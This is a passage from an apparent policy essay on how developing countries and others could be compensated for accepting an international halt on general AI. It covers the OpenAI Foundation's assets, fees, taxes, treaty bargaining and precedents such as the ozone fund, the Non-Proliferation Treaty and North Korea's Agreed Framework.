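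Whether the Foundation lost by the change depends on how well OpenAI does. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have let investors take about $272 billion in total, with everything above that going to the non-profit. The table uses that estimate to compare the two arrangements and leaves out the warrant.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Non-profit's part under the old cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
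|---:|---:|---:|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5,000 billion | $4,728 billion | $1,300 billion |

If general AI makes OpenAI extremely rich, the public loses a great deal from the Foundation's move to ordinary shares. If governments stop general AI and OpenAI earns only modest profits, the Foundation is better off with the shares, because it would have received little or nothing under the old cap. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low, and a higher estimate would make the new arrangement better than the old one over a wider range of outcomes.

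### The OpenAI Foundation today

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, a total of $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It began 2025 with about $14 million.

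The Foundation has given away very little of this so far. Its 2025 grants totalled about $41 million and went to 208 US non-profits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Spending is now rising quickly. In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026).

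The OpenAI Foundation's largest commitment is $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", or protecting society from the dangers of AI. Taylor (2025) announced it in *Built to benefit everyone* but gave no deadline. The medical programme will begin with Alzheimer's disease, open health datasets and underfunded deadly diseases. This overlaps with what a compensation programme would fund, but the Foundation has already promised the money, so it would not count as compensation.

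US law requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but 5% of its $167 billion would be $8.4 billion a year. A credible ban on more capable general AI would reduce that sum. If OpenAI's shares fell by 70%, the $167 billion would fall to about $50 billion, and 5% of that is $2.5 billion.

The Foundation could legally spend this abroad, since American charities may work in other countries and its stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. Other AI companies could set up similar foundations. When Google prepared to sell shares to the public in 2004, it promised its charitable foundation about 1% of its equity and profits, and it followed through the next year. But a foundation chooses its own causes, so a government could not promise a foundation's money to another country without the foundation's agreement.

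### Fees for licences and carve-outs

The restrictions would create a new source of money, because developers would need permission for work that anyone can do freely today. Charging developers the cost of each review would not raise much. If 200 developers a year each paid $1 million, the total would be $200 million.

An auction could raise far more, because it would tax the gain that Kaplow expects existing producers to make when a ban keeps out new ones. If the lack of competition were worth $20 billion a year to the companies that already sell general assistants, they would pay up to that much a year for the right to keep selling them. But the extra profit would come from customers paying higher prices, so the auction would partly compensate some losers at the expense of others.

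A treaty body could collect the fees itself, so the money would not have to pass through any national budget. But an agency that depended on fees for carve-outs would have a reason to approve too many. It would be safer to pay the fees into a separate compensation fund and finance the inspectors some other way.

### Ordinary taxes

Ordinary taxes are the only source of money that would be unaffected by what happens to AI companies. Rich countries' annual output is roughly $70 trillion, so a contribution of 0.1% would raise about $70 billion. Replacing the $250.8 billion that the hypothetical general AI company would have donated would take about 0.36%.

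Rich countries can better afford to pay, which is a simpler reason to ask them than the usual argument that those who gain most from the added safety should bear most of the cost. Whether rich countries gain most depends on how the gain is measured. In years of life, the average person in a poor country may gain more, because poor countries have younger populations and the young have more years to lose in a catastrophe. Rich countries gain more when the gain is measured by what people would pay for the protection, but largely because they have more money.

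Governments could start sending this money in the first year of a halt, without waiting for any company to make a profit. But taxpayers would see what they were paying, and legislators could cut the sum in any later budget.

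## What could developing countries be offered?

Rich countries could offer poor ones more than cash for accepting restrictions on general AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe three things that could be shared: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money earned from AI. They assume that general AI keeps improving. A halt would rule out some of their suggestions but barely affect the rest.

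### Resources for building AI

The resources are computing power, data, trained people, and knowledge of how to train models. Much of that knowledge could not be offered under the MIRI draft, which restricts research into better training methods.

Developing countries could still be offered computing for permitted uses. A donor could pay for time on chips in a monitored data centre, whose operator would check that nobody used them for a banned training run. Dennis and colleagues note that a donor can adjust or withdraw such access at any time. That makes it safer to give than the chips themselves, but less secure for the country receiving it.

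Narrow AI often needs little computing. The largest training run the MIRI draft would leave uncontrolled takes about 2,700 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost about $8,000 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. At that price, $1 million would pay for more than 120 such runs, each using about three times as much computing as AlphaFold 2's training run.

Data and skilled staff are probably scarcer. Most leading models work best in English. One remedy is Aya, a project by the AI company Cohere that collected open training data in dozens of neglected languages. Another idea is a data trust, which licenses data to developers in return for part of their revenue. Through such a trust, a group of Kenyan hospitals could earn money from an X-ray program trained on their data and sold in Germany.

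Trained people often leave developing countries. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A halt might slow this loss, since companies that could no longer build frontier models would have less reason to pay foreign researchers very high salaries.

Each resource is of little use without the others, and all of them need electricity and an internet connection. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend paying for digital infrastructure immediately, which donors could do under any version of the restrictions.

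### Access to finished systems

If the rules allowed only narrow AI, donors could offer software that reads X-rays, weather forecasts and tools for farmers. Under Aguirre's scheme or the MIRI draft, they could also offer today's general assistants. People in most countries can already use some of these for free, but heavier use is expensive. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, more than a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Buying it for a million teachers and nurses would cost $240 million a year.

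Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although some customers in rich countries would disguise their location to get the lower price. Under a halt, a company that no longer had to train the next model could afford to cut its prices, but it would also face less competition and so less pressure to cut them.

Donors may have their own reasons for sharing access. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to support other countries' access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing (CNAS, 2025). Such access could also help a halt last, because a country with good tools has less reason to build a rival general model. But it could confirm poor countries' suspicion that rich countries want them to remain customers.

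### Money

Developing countries could be offered cash, which their governments could spend on AI or on something they need more, such as teachers' salaries. Dennis and colleagues suggest that rich countries could increase their aid budgets, or that governments and AI companies could pay into a global fund.

They also discuss an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body would buy shares throughout the AI industry and pay the dividends to people around the world. If general AI kept advancing, the fund would grow as workers began to lose their jobs to AI, so the fund would act as a kind of insurance. This insurance would fail under a ban, because the shares would lose value just as poor countries lost the growth they had hoped for.

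Ordinary aid doesn't have that flaw, but it depends on donors' generosity. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit sharing, in the narrower sense that diplomats might use, leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, while power sharing noticeably changes it. A moderate grant or monitored access to a model counts as benefit sharing. Power sharing includes providing unmonitored chips, a say in how advanced AI is governed, or a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough chips run the model without the developer's permission. The boundary is blurred because a very large sum that the giver cannot take back also gives the receiver power.

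A state that gave up a serious AI programme would probably insist on some power as well as benefits. If it accepted only benefits, the United States could later resume its own programme and cut them off, leaving the state with neither a programme nor benefits.

But sharing technology can intensify a race, according to a 2022 study by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that Dennis and colleagues cite. Suppose that winning a race to advanced AI is worth 100 to a state that is behind, and that taking part costs 10. With a 5% chance of winning, the state would lose 5 on average, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises the chance to 30%, the state would gain 20 on average, so it joins.

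Money can instead discourage the state from racing if the payments stop when it starts. In the example, a payment worth 25 would keep the state out of the race even after it had received the technology.

During a halt, the riskiest gifts would be those that could help a secret general AI project, such as chips or expertise in training large models. A program that reads X-rays would not help such a project.

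### What the draft agreements promise

Several proposals for controlling AI promise to share its benefits. The harshest is Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty that would forbid members to develop or even use models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), only a single international laboratory could develop advanced AI. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes an alliance led by the United States and other democracies that would regulate frontier AI without halting it. The most recent is Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025).

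| Proposal | Operative words | What they would require if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, Article VII | "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" | Members must work on a plan for sharing |
| MAGIC | "benefits distributed equitably among signatories" | Members must create a way to share the laboratory's results |
| O'Keefe | "would be obligated to contribute" | The states that gain most must pay into sharing programmes |
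| MIRI draft | "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" | Nothing; Scher and colleagues mention these as possible inducements |
| Oxford framework | "redistribution of economic gains" | Nothing by itself; it is a set of options for governments |

None of these promises binds anyone today. If rich states adopted O'Keefe's, it would bind them more tightly than the others would. Part of its stated purpose is to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, computing power to run them, training and cash, but O'Keefe does not specify the amounts.

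Article VII of Miotti's treaty is much weaker. A rich state could attend every meeting, find a reason to reject every plan, and still claim to have collaborated in good faith. A stronger clause would name who pays whom, how much and by when. Miotti is far more exact about what members give up. His treaty bans the use of models above the limit, so poor countries would also lose many of the free assistants they have now.

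MAGIC fits a world of narrow AI best, at least to begin with. Its laboratory would start with specialised scientific systems and might look for a cure for cancer. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that sharing such a discovery with one more country costs little or nothing, and expect this to attract members. But a cure gives countries a reason to join only if non-members cannot have it. The consortium would have to withhold it from patients whose governments had refused to sign, or publish it and lose the inducement.

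### The price of a signature

A country that stays out of a treaty still enjoys most of the safety it provides, so to persuade that country to join, the members must offer at least as much as it would lose by signing. How much more it can get depends on how badly the members need it to join.

The table compares two imaginary countries, one with AI laboratories and data centres and one with neither. The figures are made up and in billions of dollars.

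| | Country with laboratories | Country without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety gained from the others' halt, whether or not it signs | 100 | 100 |
| Growth lost through the others' halt, whether or not it signs | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of signing | 20 | 2 |
| Extra safety for itself if it signs | 4 | 0 |
| Least it would accept to sign | 16 | 2 |
| Most the members would pay for its signature | 60 | 3 |

The country with laboratories would sign for anything over $16 billion, and a skilled negotiator might get close to $60 billion. The other country can get $3 billion at most because it has no AI programme to give up, so the members lose little if it refuses.

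Yet both countries lose the same $30 billion in growth whether or not they sign, because the better general models they hoped to buy never appear. The payment therefore buys the signature and has almost nothing to do with how much the halt cost the country. If the safety really is worth $100 billion to each, both still gain overall, but a government that thinks the danger is small will see mainly the loss.

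Paying countries to give up laboratories also encourages them to build some. The country without any could spend $10 billion on a data centre and then demand $16 billion or more to stop using it for general AI. Members could discourage this by basing payments on what each country had on a date before the negotiations began.

Poor countries could get more by bargaining together. If one of them refuses to sign, the members lose $3 billion. If fifty refuse together, they might create a worthwhile market for a rival supplier of chips and models, and the members might lose $500 billion instead of $150 billion. Each country could then ask for up to $10 billion.

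*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests looking for countries whose markets give them bargaining power, and for regional alliances. Its main example is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market at the time of writing. India could probably bargain well for itself, but it is less clear why it would bargain for a country like Malawi.

### Payments or penalties

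Penalties cost the members less than payments do. Suppose the members refused to sell AI chips to non-members, and this would cost the country with laboratories $25 billion. That country would then sign without being paid, because signing costs it only $16 billion after subtracting the value of the extra safety. It would still be $16 billion worse off than if it had faced no penalty and had not signed.

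Most of the proposals, including the MIRI draft, MAGIC and Chips for Peace, would pressure countries to join by restricting non-members' access to chips. Scher and colleagues would add economic sanctions if necessary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends a milder version for existing American policy, using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states".

Some evidence suggests that economic pressure helps treaties work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a study finding that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. It also describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues that draws on this finding. An international body would certify countries that met its safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. But trade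 treaties may succeed partly because governments already wanted to trade, and a treaty that requires them to give something up would lack that advantage.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives more support to rewards. It uses a mathematical model of teams racing to dominate a field with AI. A team can take precautions, which costs money and slows it down, or skip them and risk a disaster. Safe teams can punish a reckless rival by slowing it down, or reward another safe team by helping it go faster. Either step also slows the team that takes it. Punishment can restrain reckless teams, but it can also hold back innovation where society would have benefited from more speed. Rewards avoid that problem in several of the cases studied.

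The result depends on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the gains of the team that took the risk and harms nobody else. That assumption does not fit catastrophic AI. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, society in the model does better with the reckless approach whenever the risk of disaster is below a third. Those odds would be unacceptable if the disaster could kill everyone, so excessive caution would be a much smaller worry and the case for punishment would be stronger.

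Chip penalties also work badly against the poorest countries, which buy hardly any AI chips. The members would have to threaten to cut other trade or aid instead, and poor people would suffer most of the harm.

### Objections to sharing

Dennis and colleagues discuss five objections to benefit sharing, and a halt would change several of their answers.

Sharing AI may be unnecessary because it already spreads through the market. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2, and prices have fallen quickly. Dennis and colleagues argue that cost can still be a barrier. At late 2024 prices, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. That barrier may not last, since prices could keep falling even during a halt. The market is much less likely to supply narrow AI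 tools for diseases whose patients cannot pay.

Sharing may also be impractical, since many governments and companies would have to take costly steps at the same time, and donors often miss their targets. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with cheap and uncontroversial projects, which might also build trust. This is sensible, but a government that is giving up an AI programme will want more than a small project such as an internet cable.

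A more serious worry is that sharing could help terrorists or add competitors to the race. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping a model on their own computers and controlling how outsiders use it, and data centre operators can watch for suspicious work. Restrictions on general AI would also help, because there would be fewer dangerous models to share.

Powerful states may refuse to share anything they consider strategically valuable. Dennis and colleagues answer that sharing can also win allies and customers. During a halt, governments might be more willing to share today's models, because these would no longer lead quickly to better ones. They would probably guard chips more closely, since anyone planning to break the treaty would need them.

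Sharing could also become a tool of coercion. Rich states could block a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the controls in return for concessions. Or a country's hospitals could come to rely on a foreign system, and its owner could later threaten to switch it off. Dennis and colleagues suggest involving the recipients in designing the programme, which might help, but the owner would still be able to switch the system off.

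The MIRI draft comes uncomfortably close to the first kind of coercion, because it would restrict chip sales to non-members and offer access to computing as a reward for joining. Its defenders can reply that the restriction is meant to prevent a catastrophe and would apply to its authors' own countries too. A finance minister who doubted the danger might still see little difference between the draft's terms and coercion.

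### Closing the road to growth

Rich countries grew partly by mastering advanced technology, and a narrow-only treaty would stop other countries from mastering general AI. Dennis and colleagues mention a similar grievance about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left a lasting inequality between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. The MIRI draft would also preserve an inequality, because companies that had already trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations could keep selling them, while a newcomer in Nigeria could not legally train one of the same size.

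Wiaterek and Snoeij say that many poorer countries want control over AI as well as its products, and warn that sharing may leave them dependent on the giver. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *从人工智能“时代之问”，到29国签署协定* (2026), similarly argues that using another country's AI is not terrible unless the country using it has no alternative.

Even without restrictions, the poorest countries have little chance of building frontier AI. Huxiu cites World Bank figures showing that in June 2025 low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres, while high-income countries had 77%. Malawi, for example, has almost no chance of building its own frontier model, so its main loss would be the chance to use better foreign ones. Its universities could still train small, narrow models without permission.

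The charge has more force for countries such as India and Brazil, which might have built strong general models within a decade or two. The United States and China would also stop, and would give up more than anyone else, but they would stop when they were already ahead, with trained models, experienced researchers and most of the chips.

Advocates of a halt can also argue that general AI is not worth keeping as an option if it would lead to catastrophe. That argument depends on a judgement about risk, and most developing countries have had little part in making it.

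### A vote as well as money

Dennis and colleagues suggest "sharing governance" as a further kind of benefit. A UN advisory body found that the G7 countries had joined all seven of the non-UN international AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries had joined none. In July 2026 Secretary-General Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

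Scher and colleagues propose a two-member governing council, arguing that a small group can change the rules quickly as AI develops. Others could join later, mainly states with significant power or influence over AI, a description that doesn't fit most African countries. O'Keefe would give the countries that receive benefits more say, putting them "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share.

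The great powers would give up little by letting developing countries vote on how to spend a compensation fund, and this would not weaken the halt. Giving them a vote on the training limit would be a much larger concession. The great powers might fear that a majority would raise the limit too soon, while other countries might fear that two governments would keep it in place forever. One compromise would let the recipients run the fund but allow the limit to change only if both great powers and a majority of the other members agreed.

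A seat is of limited use to a country without people who can judge the technical evidence. Huxiu makes this point about countries that lack their own engineers and research institutes. Money for training inspectors and advisers would therefore help these countries use their vote well.

### Funds and organisations in 2026

On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. It is an intergovernmental body with its headquarters in the city, and it is meant to promote both cooperation on AI and its governance. The next day President Xi announced what China would offer developing countries:

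- 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years
- centres for applying AI, set up with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN
- an AI weather-warning system called Mazu, for use in 30 countries.

These are promises of training places and projects, with no total funding figure. If 130 countries shared the places equally, each could send about eight people a year. Huxiu sensibly suggests judging Mazu by whether local staff can keep it running and improve it after the foreign team leaves.

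The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-supported network that will help others develop AI skills. Guterres also said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, but did not say how large it would be.

Western governments have offered small sums. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI training and access in developing countries. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI projects in Africa. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI.

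All these offers are available even without a halt, so they would not count as compensation for one. They also give poor countries an alternative. O'Keefe warned that his alliance might have to compete with Chinese technology that comes with fewer conditions. If the United States and China led a treaty together, they would have less reason to outbid each other, and poor countries would lose some of the bargaining power the rivalry gives them now.

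## Have earlier bargains of this kind paid out?

Governments have made offers like these before, to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, oil or harmful chemicals, and to workers who lost protection from imports. Most paid out late or only in part. The clearest success is the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

In the last column of the table, "restraint" means whatever the donors wanted in return.

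| Bargain | Promised | Paid or delivered | Who controls the money | Did the restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Help with peaceful nuclear technology; no fixed sum, but a fund with a target of €96m for 2024 | 95% of the 2024 target; €135.4m with other contributions | The atomic energy agency's board | Mostly |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | Two reactors costing about $4.6bn, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | $1.56bn spent but no reactor finished; over 2.9m tonnes of oil by late 2001 | The donors | For eight years, and only in part |
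| Multilateral Fund for the ozone layer, 1991 | Budgets of $6.2bn for 1991–2026, some of it carried over from one period to the next | $5.1bn received by May 2025 | Donors and recipients equally | Almost completely |
| Climate finance, 2009 | $100bn a year by 2020 | $83.3bn in 2020; $115.9bn in 2022 | Mainly donors and development banks | No, global emissions kept rising |
| Loss and damage fund, 2022 | Roughly $800m in pledges | About half by late 2025 | A board with a small majority from developing countries | It asked for none |
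| Ecuador's Yasuní oil, 2007 | $3.6bn requested | $13.3m | A committee led by Ecuador | Until 2013 |
| WHO pandemic agreement, 2025 | 20% of the output of pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests | Nothing yet | The WHO would distribute the products | Too early to tell |
| US Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 | Income support and retraining | Up to $450m a year for training under a 2015 law | Congress and the Labor Department | Trade stayed fairly open until 2018 |

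### The ozone fund

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, which manufacturers then used in fridges, spray cans and foam. China and India stayed out at first. Millions of their families were about to buy a first fridge, the substitutes cost more, and rich countries had done most of the damage. In 1990 the rich countries offered a fund of $160 million for the first three years, plus up to $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Developing countries also got about ten extra years to meet the limits.

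The fund pays the "incremental cost" of giving up a chemical, meaning the extra cost of switching to a substitute. Governments apply on behalf of their factories through one of four agencies, and a committee compares each request with a maximum price per kilogram. The Multilateral Fund (2025) sets the maximum for makers of household fridges at $13.76 per kilogram of HFCs, the coolants that replaced many of the earlier chemicals. A factory that uses 50 tonnes a year could get up to $688,000, including up to $287,500 for higher running costs.

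When a chemical plant closes, the fund can also pay for lost profits and displaced workers. It covers only plants that existed before a cut-off date, which stops people from building one to collect money for closing it.

Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the committee. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

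By May 2025 the fund had approved $4.28 billion of projects. These projects had eliminated 498,605 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the harm each one does, at a cost of about $8.60 per kilogram. That was slightly more tonnes than planned. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

Some producers have cheated. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Those emissions then fell sharply. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, are also higher than countries report.

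The fund was only one reason for the protocol's success. Members may not trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries another reason to join. Large producers such as DuPont also had substitutes to sell, so they stood to gain from a ban on the old products.

### Nuclear technology for countries without the bomb

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and required members with the means to help them get it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on MIRI's draft treaty, describes access to nuclear power as a kind of compensation for countries that gave up the bomb.

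The treaty did not say how much help anyone would get. Much of the help comes through the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that also inspects nuclear sites. The programme's main fund depends on voluntary contributions. In 2024 the fund reached 95% of its €96 million target. The IAEA reports that 50 of its 177 member states paid nothing, however, and 16 paid only part of their share. The target rose to €98 million for 2025, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024).

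With other contributions, the programme had €135.4 million in 2024 to support 151 countries and territories, or about €900,000 each, according to the IAEA. Most of the work, such as radiotherapy for cancer, concerned health, nutrition and farming, and very little of it provides electricity. Only about thirty countries have nuclear power, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. Even this modest programme is not secure. In 2023, late payments to the agency caused a cash shortage that put its work in doubt.

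Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. But €900,000 a year is far too little to explain why a country like Germany or Japan went without them. American military protection and the threat of sanctions probably mattered much more. The technical cooperation programme is hardly a reward for restraint, since it also helps Pakistan, which built a bomb and never signed the treaty.

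Article V of the treaty also promised countries without bombs a share of the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours. None of these countries ever received one, because the idea turned out to be dangerous and uneconomic. Countries that thought they were giving up something valuable had lost almost nothing. Some of the benefits expected from general AI may also turn out to be worth little, though nobody can know in advance which ones.

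### North Korea's reactors

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant that could give it plutonium for bombs. The United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and fuel oil until the first one was running.

KEDO, a consortium founded by the United States, South Korea and Japan, managed the work. Those three countries and, later, the European atomic energy body sat on its executive board, but North Korea did not. GAO (1997) put the cost of the reactors at $4 billion, most of which South Korea and Japan were expected to pay.

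Most of the promised oil arrived. The Congressional Research Service (2002) describes a schedule of 50,000 tons in 1995 and 500,000 a year after that, or about 3 million by the end of 2001. KEDO had delivered more than 2.9 million by November 2001, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. But Congress had to vote for the money every year, and the annual cost rose from about $30 million to over $100 million. After a North Korean missile test in 1998, Congress cut the oil budget, then restored it with new conditions.

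The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO broke ground in 1997, signed the main construction contract in December 1999 and poured the first concrete for the main buildings in August 2002. By then the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The deal also left out the power lines needed to carry the electricity.

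In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped its oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its old reactor and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, giving the oil cut-off as one of its reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). KEDO ended the reactor project in May 2006 after spending $1.56 billion, of which South Korea had paid $1.13 billion. North Korea tested its first bomb that October.

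North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years, which was a real achievement given that the country received only some fuel oil and unfinished reactors in return. Each side could fairly accuse the other of breaking the deal, because North Korea had cheated and the reactors were already years late before anyone announced the cheating.

### Money for the climate

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count, the total was $83.3 billion in 2020 and did not pass the target until 2022, when it reached $115.9 billion.

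The promise didn't set each country's share or define exactly what counted, so donors could count a loan at its full value. If a government lends $100 million at close to market rates and gets it all back with interest, it has given up very little, yet it can report $100 million of climate finance. Loans made up more than two thirds of the public money in 2022. Oxfam estimated that the real value of that year's support was at most $35 billion.

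In 2024 rich countries agreed to lead a larger effort, worth at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Some have already fallen behind on their pledges. Germany missed its target of €6 billion in 2025, and other important donors are also cutting their funding, according to *Multilateral climate funds* (Eckstein, 2026).

The fund for loss and damage is instead meant to help countries recover from harm climate change has already done. Governments agreed to create it in 2022, after small island states had asked for something similar for about thirty years. Estimates of the need run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but the pledges came to roughly $800 million. The United States pledged $17.5 million and left the fund's board in 2025.

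Rich countries accepted the fund only on the understanding that it involved no "liability or compensation". They feared that accepting an obligation to pay for one flood would expose them to claims for every later one. A fund for countries that lose from AI restrictions would probably face the same objection, and its founders might have to avoid calling the payments compensation.

### Oil under the rainforest

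In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, one of the richest places on Earth for wildlife, if other countries paid half of what the oil would earn. The sum came to $3.6 billion over 13 years.

The UN Development Programme held donors' money in a trust fund, which would pay for renewable energy and conservation. Donors received certificates promising a refund if Ecuador ever drilled. But Germany, the most promising donor, withdrew its support for the fund in 2010. Its development minister, Dirk Niebel, objected to paying a country for not doing something, since other oil producers could then ask for the same.

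By August 2013 the fund had received $13.3 million, less than 0.5% of the target, and Correa cancelled the plan. Drilling began in 2016. In 2023, 59% of Ecuador's voters chose to stop it, with no foreign payment on offer. The government closed the first well in 2024 but said that closing the rest would take years.

Ecuador's loss was quite easy to estimate, because geologists knew roughly how much oil was there and the price of oil was public. But the donors had little to show their taxpayers for the money, and an oil company could start drilling if a later government allowed it.

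### Vaccines in return for virus samples

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011. Under that settlement, companies that use the WHO's flu network pay a combined $28 million a year, and manufacturers promise part of their future pandemic vaccine output.

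The WHO pandemic agreement would extend the idea to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new germs. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them. At least half of that would be free, and the rest would be offered at affordable prices.

The World Health Assembly adopted the main text in May 2025 but left the detailed terms of this exchange to an annex. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it. The agreement is not in force, and the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is not part of it.

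Unlike a fixed sum of money, a share of output grows with production and keeps its value when prices rise. A treaty could also use this approach for narrow medical AI, by reserving for poor countries 20% of the supply of any drug developed under a medical carve-out. But the promise would have to be kept in the middle of an emergency, when every government wants the same doses for its own people. During the covid pandemic, COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022.

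### American workers and cheap imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance compensated individuals rather than countries. Congress created it in 1962, partly to win union support for lower tariffs. Workers who lost their jobs to imports could get retraining, extra income support and help with moving costs, and a later version added help with health insurance.

Trade Adjustment Assistance at first required workers to prove that a tariff cut was the main cause of their loss, and no group qualified until 1969. Congress loosened the test in 1974, but the programme stayed small compared with the harm. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American regions that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. In the more exposed regions, disability payments rose by over thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance.

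Studies disagree about whether the programme helped the people it reached. An evaluation for the Labor Department by the research company Mathematica (2012) matched participants with similar unemployed workers who had not taken part. Four years later the participants still earned somewhat less, mainly because they had spent much of that time in training. The evaluation estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

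Benjamin Hyman (2018) found the opposite in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others, so Hyman compared workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones. Those who qualified earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although by the end they no longer earned more per year.

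Hyman's result is probably more reliable, because an investigator's leniency has little to do with a worker's prospects. People who choose retraining, by contrast, may differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't remove. The longer follow-up also matters, since training lowers a worker's income at first and raises it later.

The programme's wage insurance looks particularly promising. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, 2024) found that this got people back to work sooner, and that the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered its cost.

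Congress let the programme stop accepting new workers in July 2022. By then both parties had largely turned against free trade, and the United States had been raising tariffs since 2018. A better-funded programme might have kept more voters in favour of open trade, but nobody can be sure.

### Costs that fit on an invoice

The ozone fund had several advantages. Its costs were easy to define, it paid before or alongside the cuts, recipients had an equal vote, factories had a substitute to switch to, and the total bill was small. One clear success cannot show which of these mattered most, though the failures give some clues. Some of these advantages would carry over to AI better than others.

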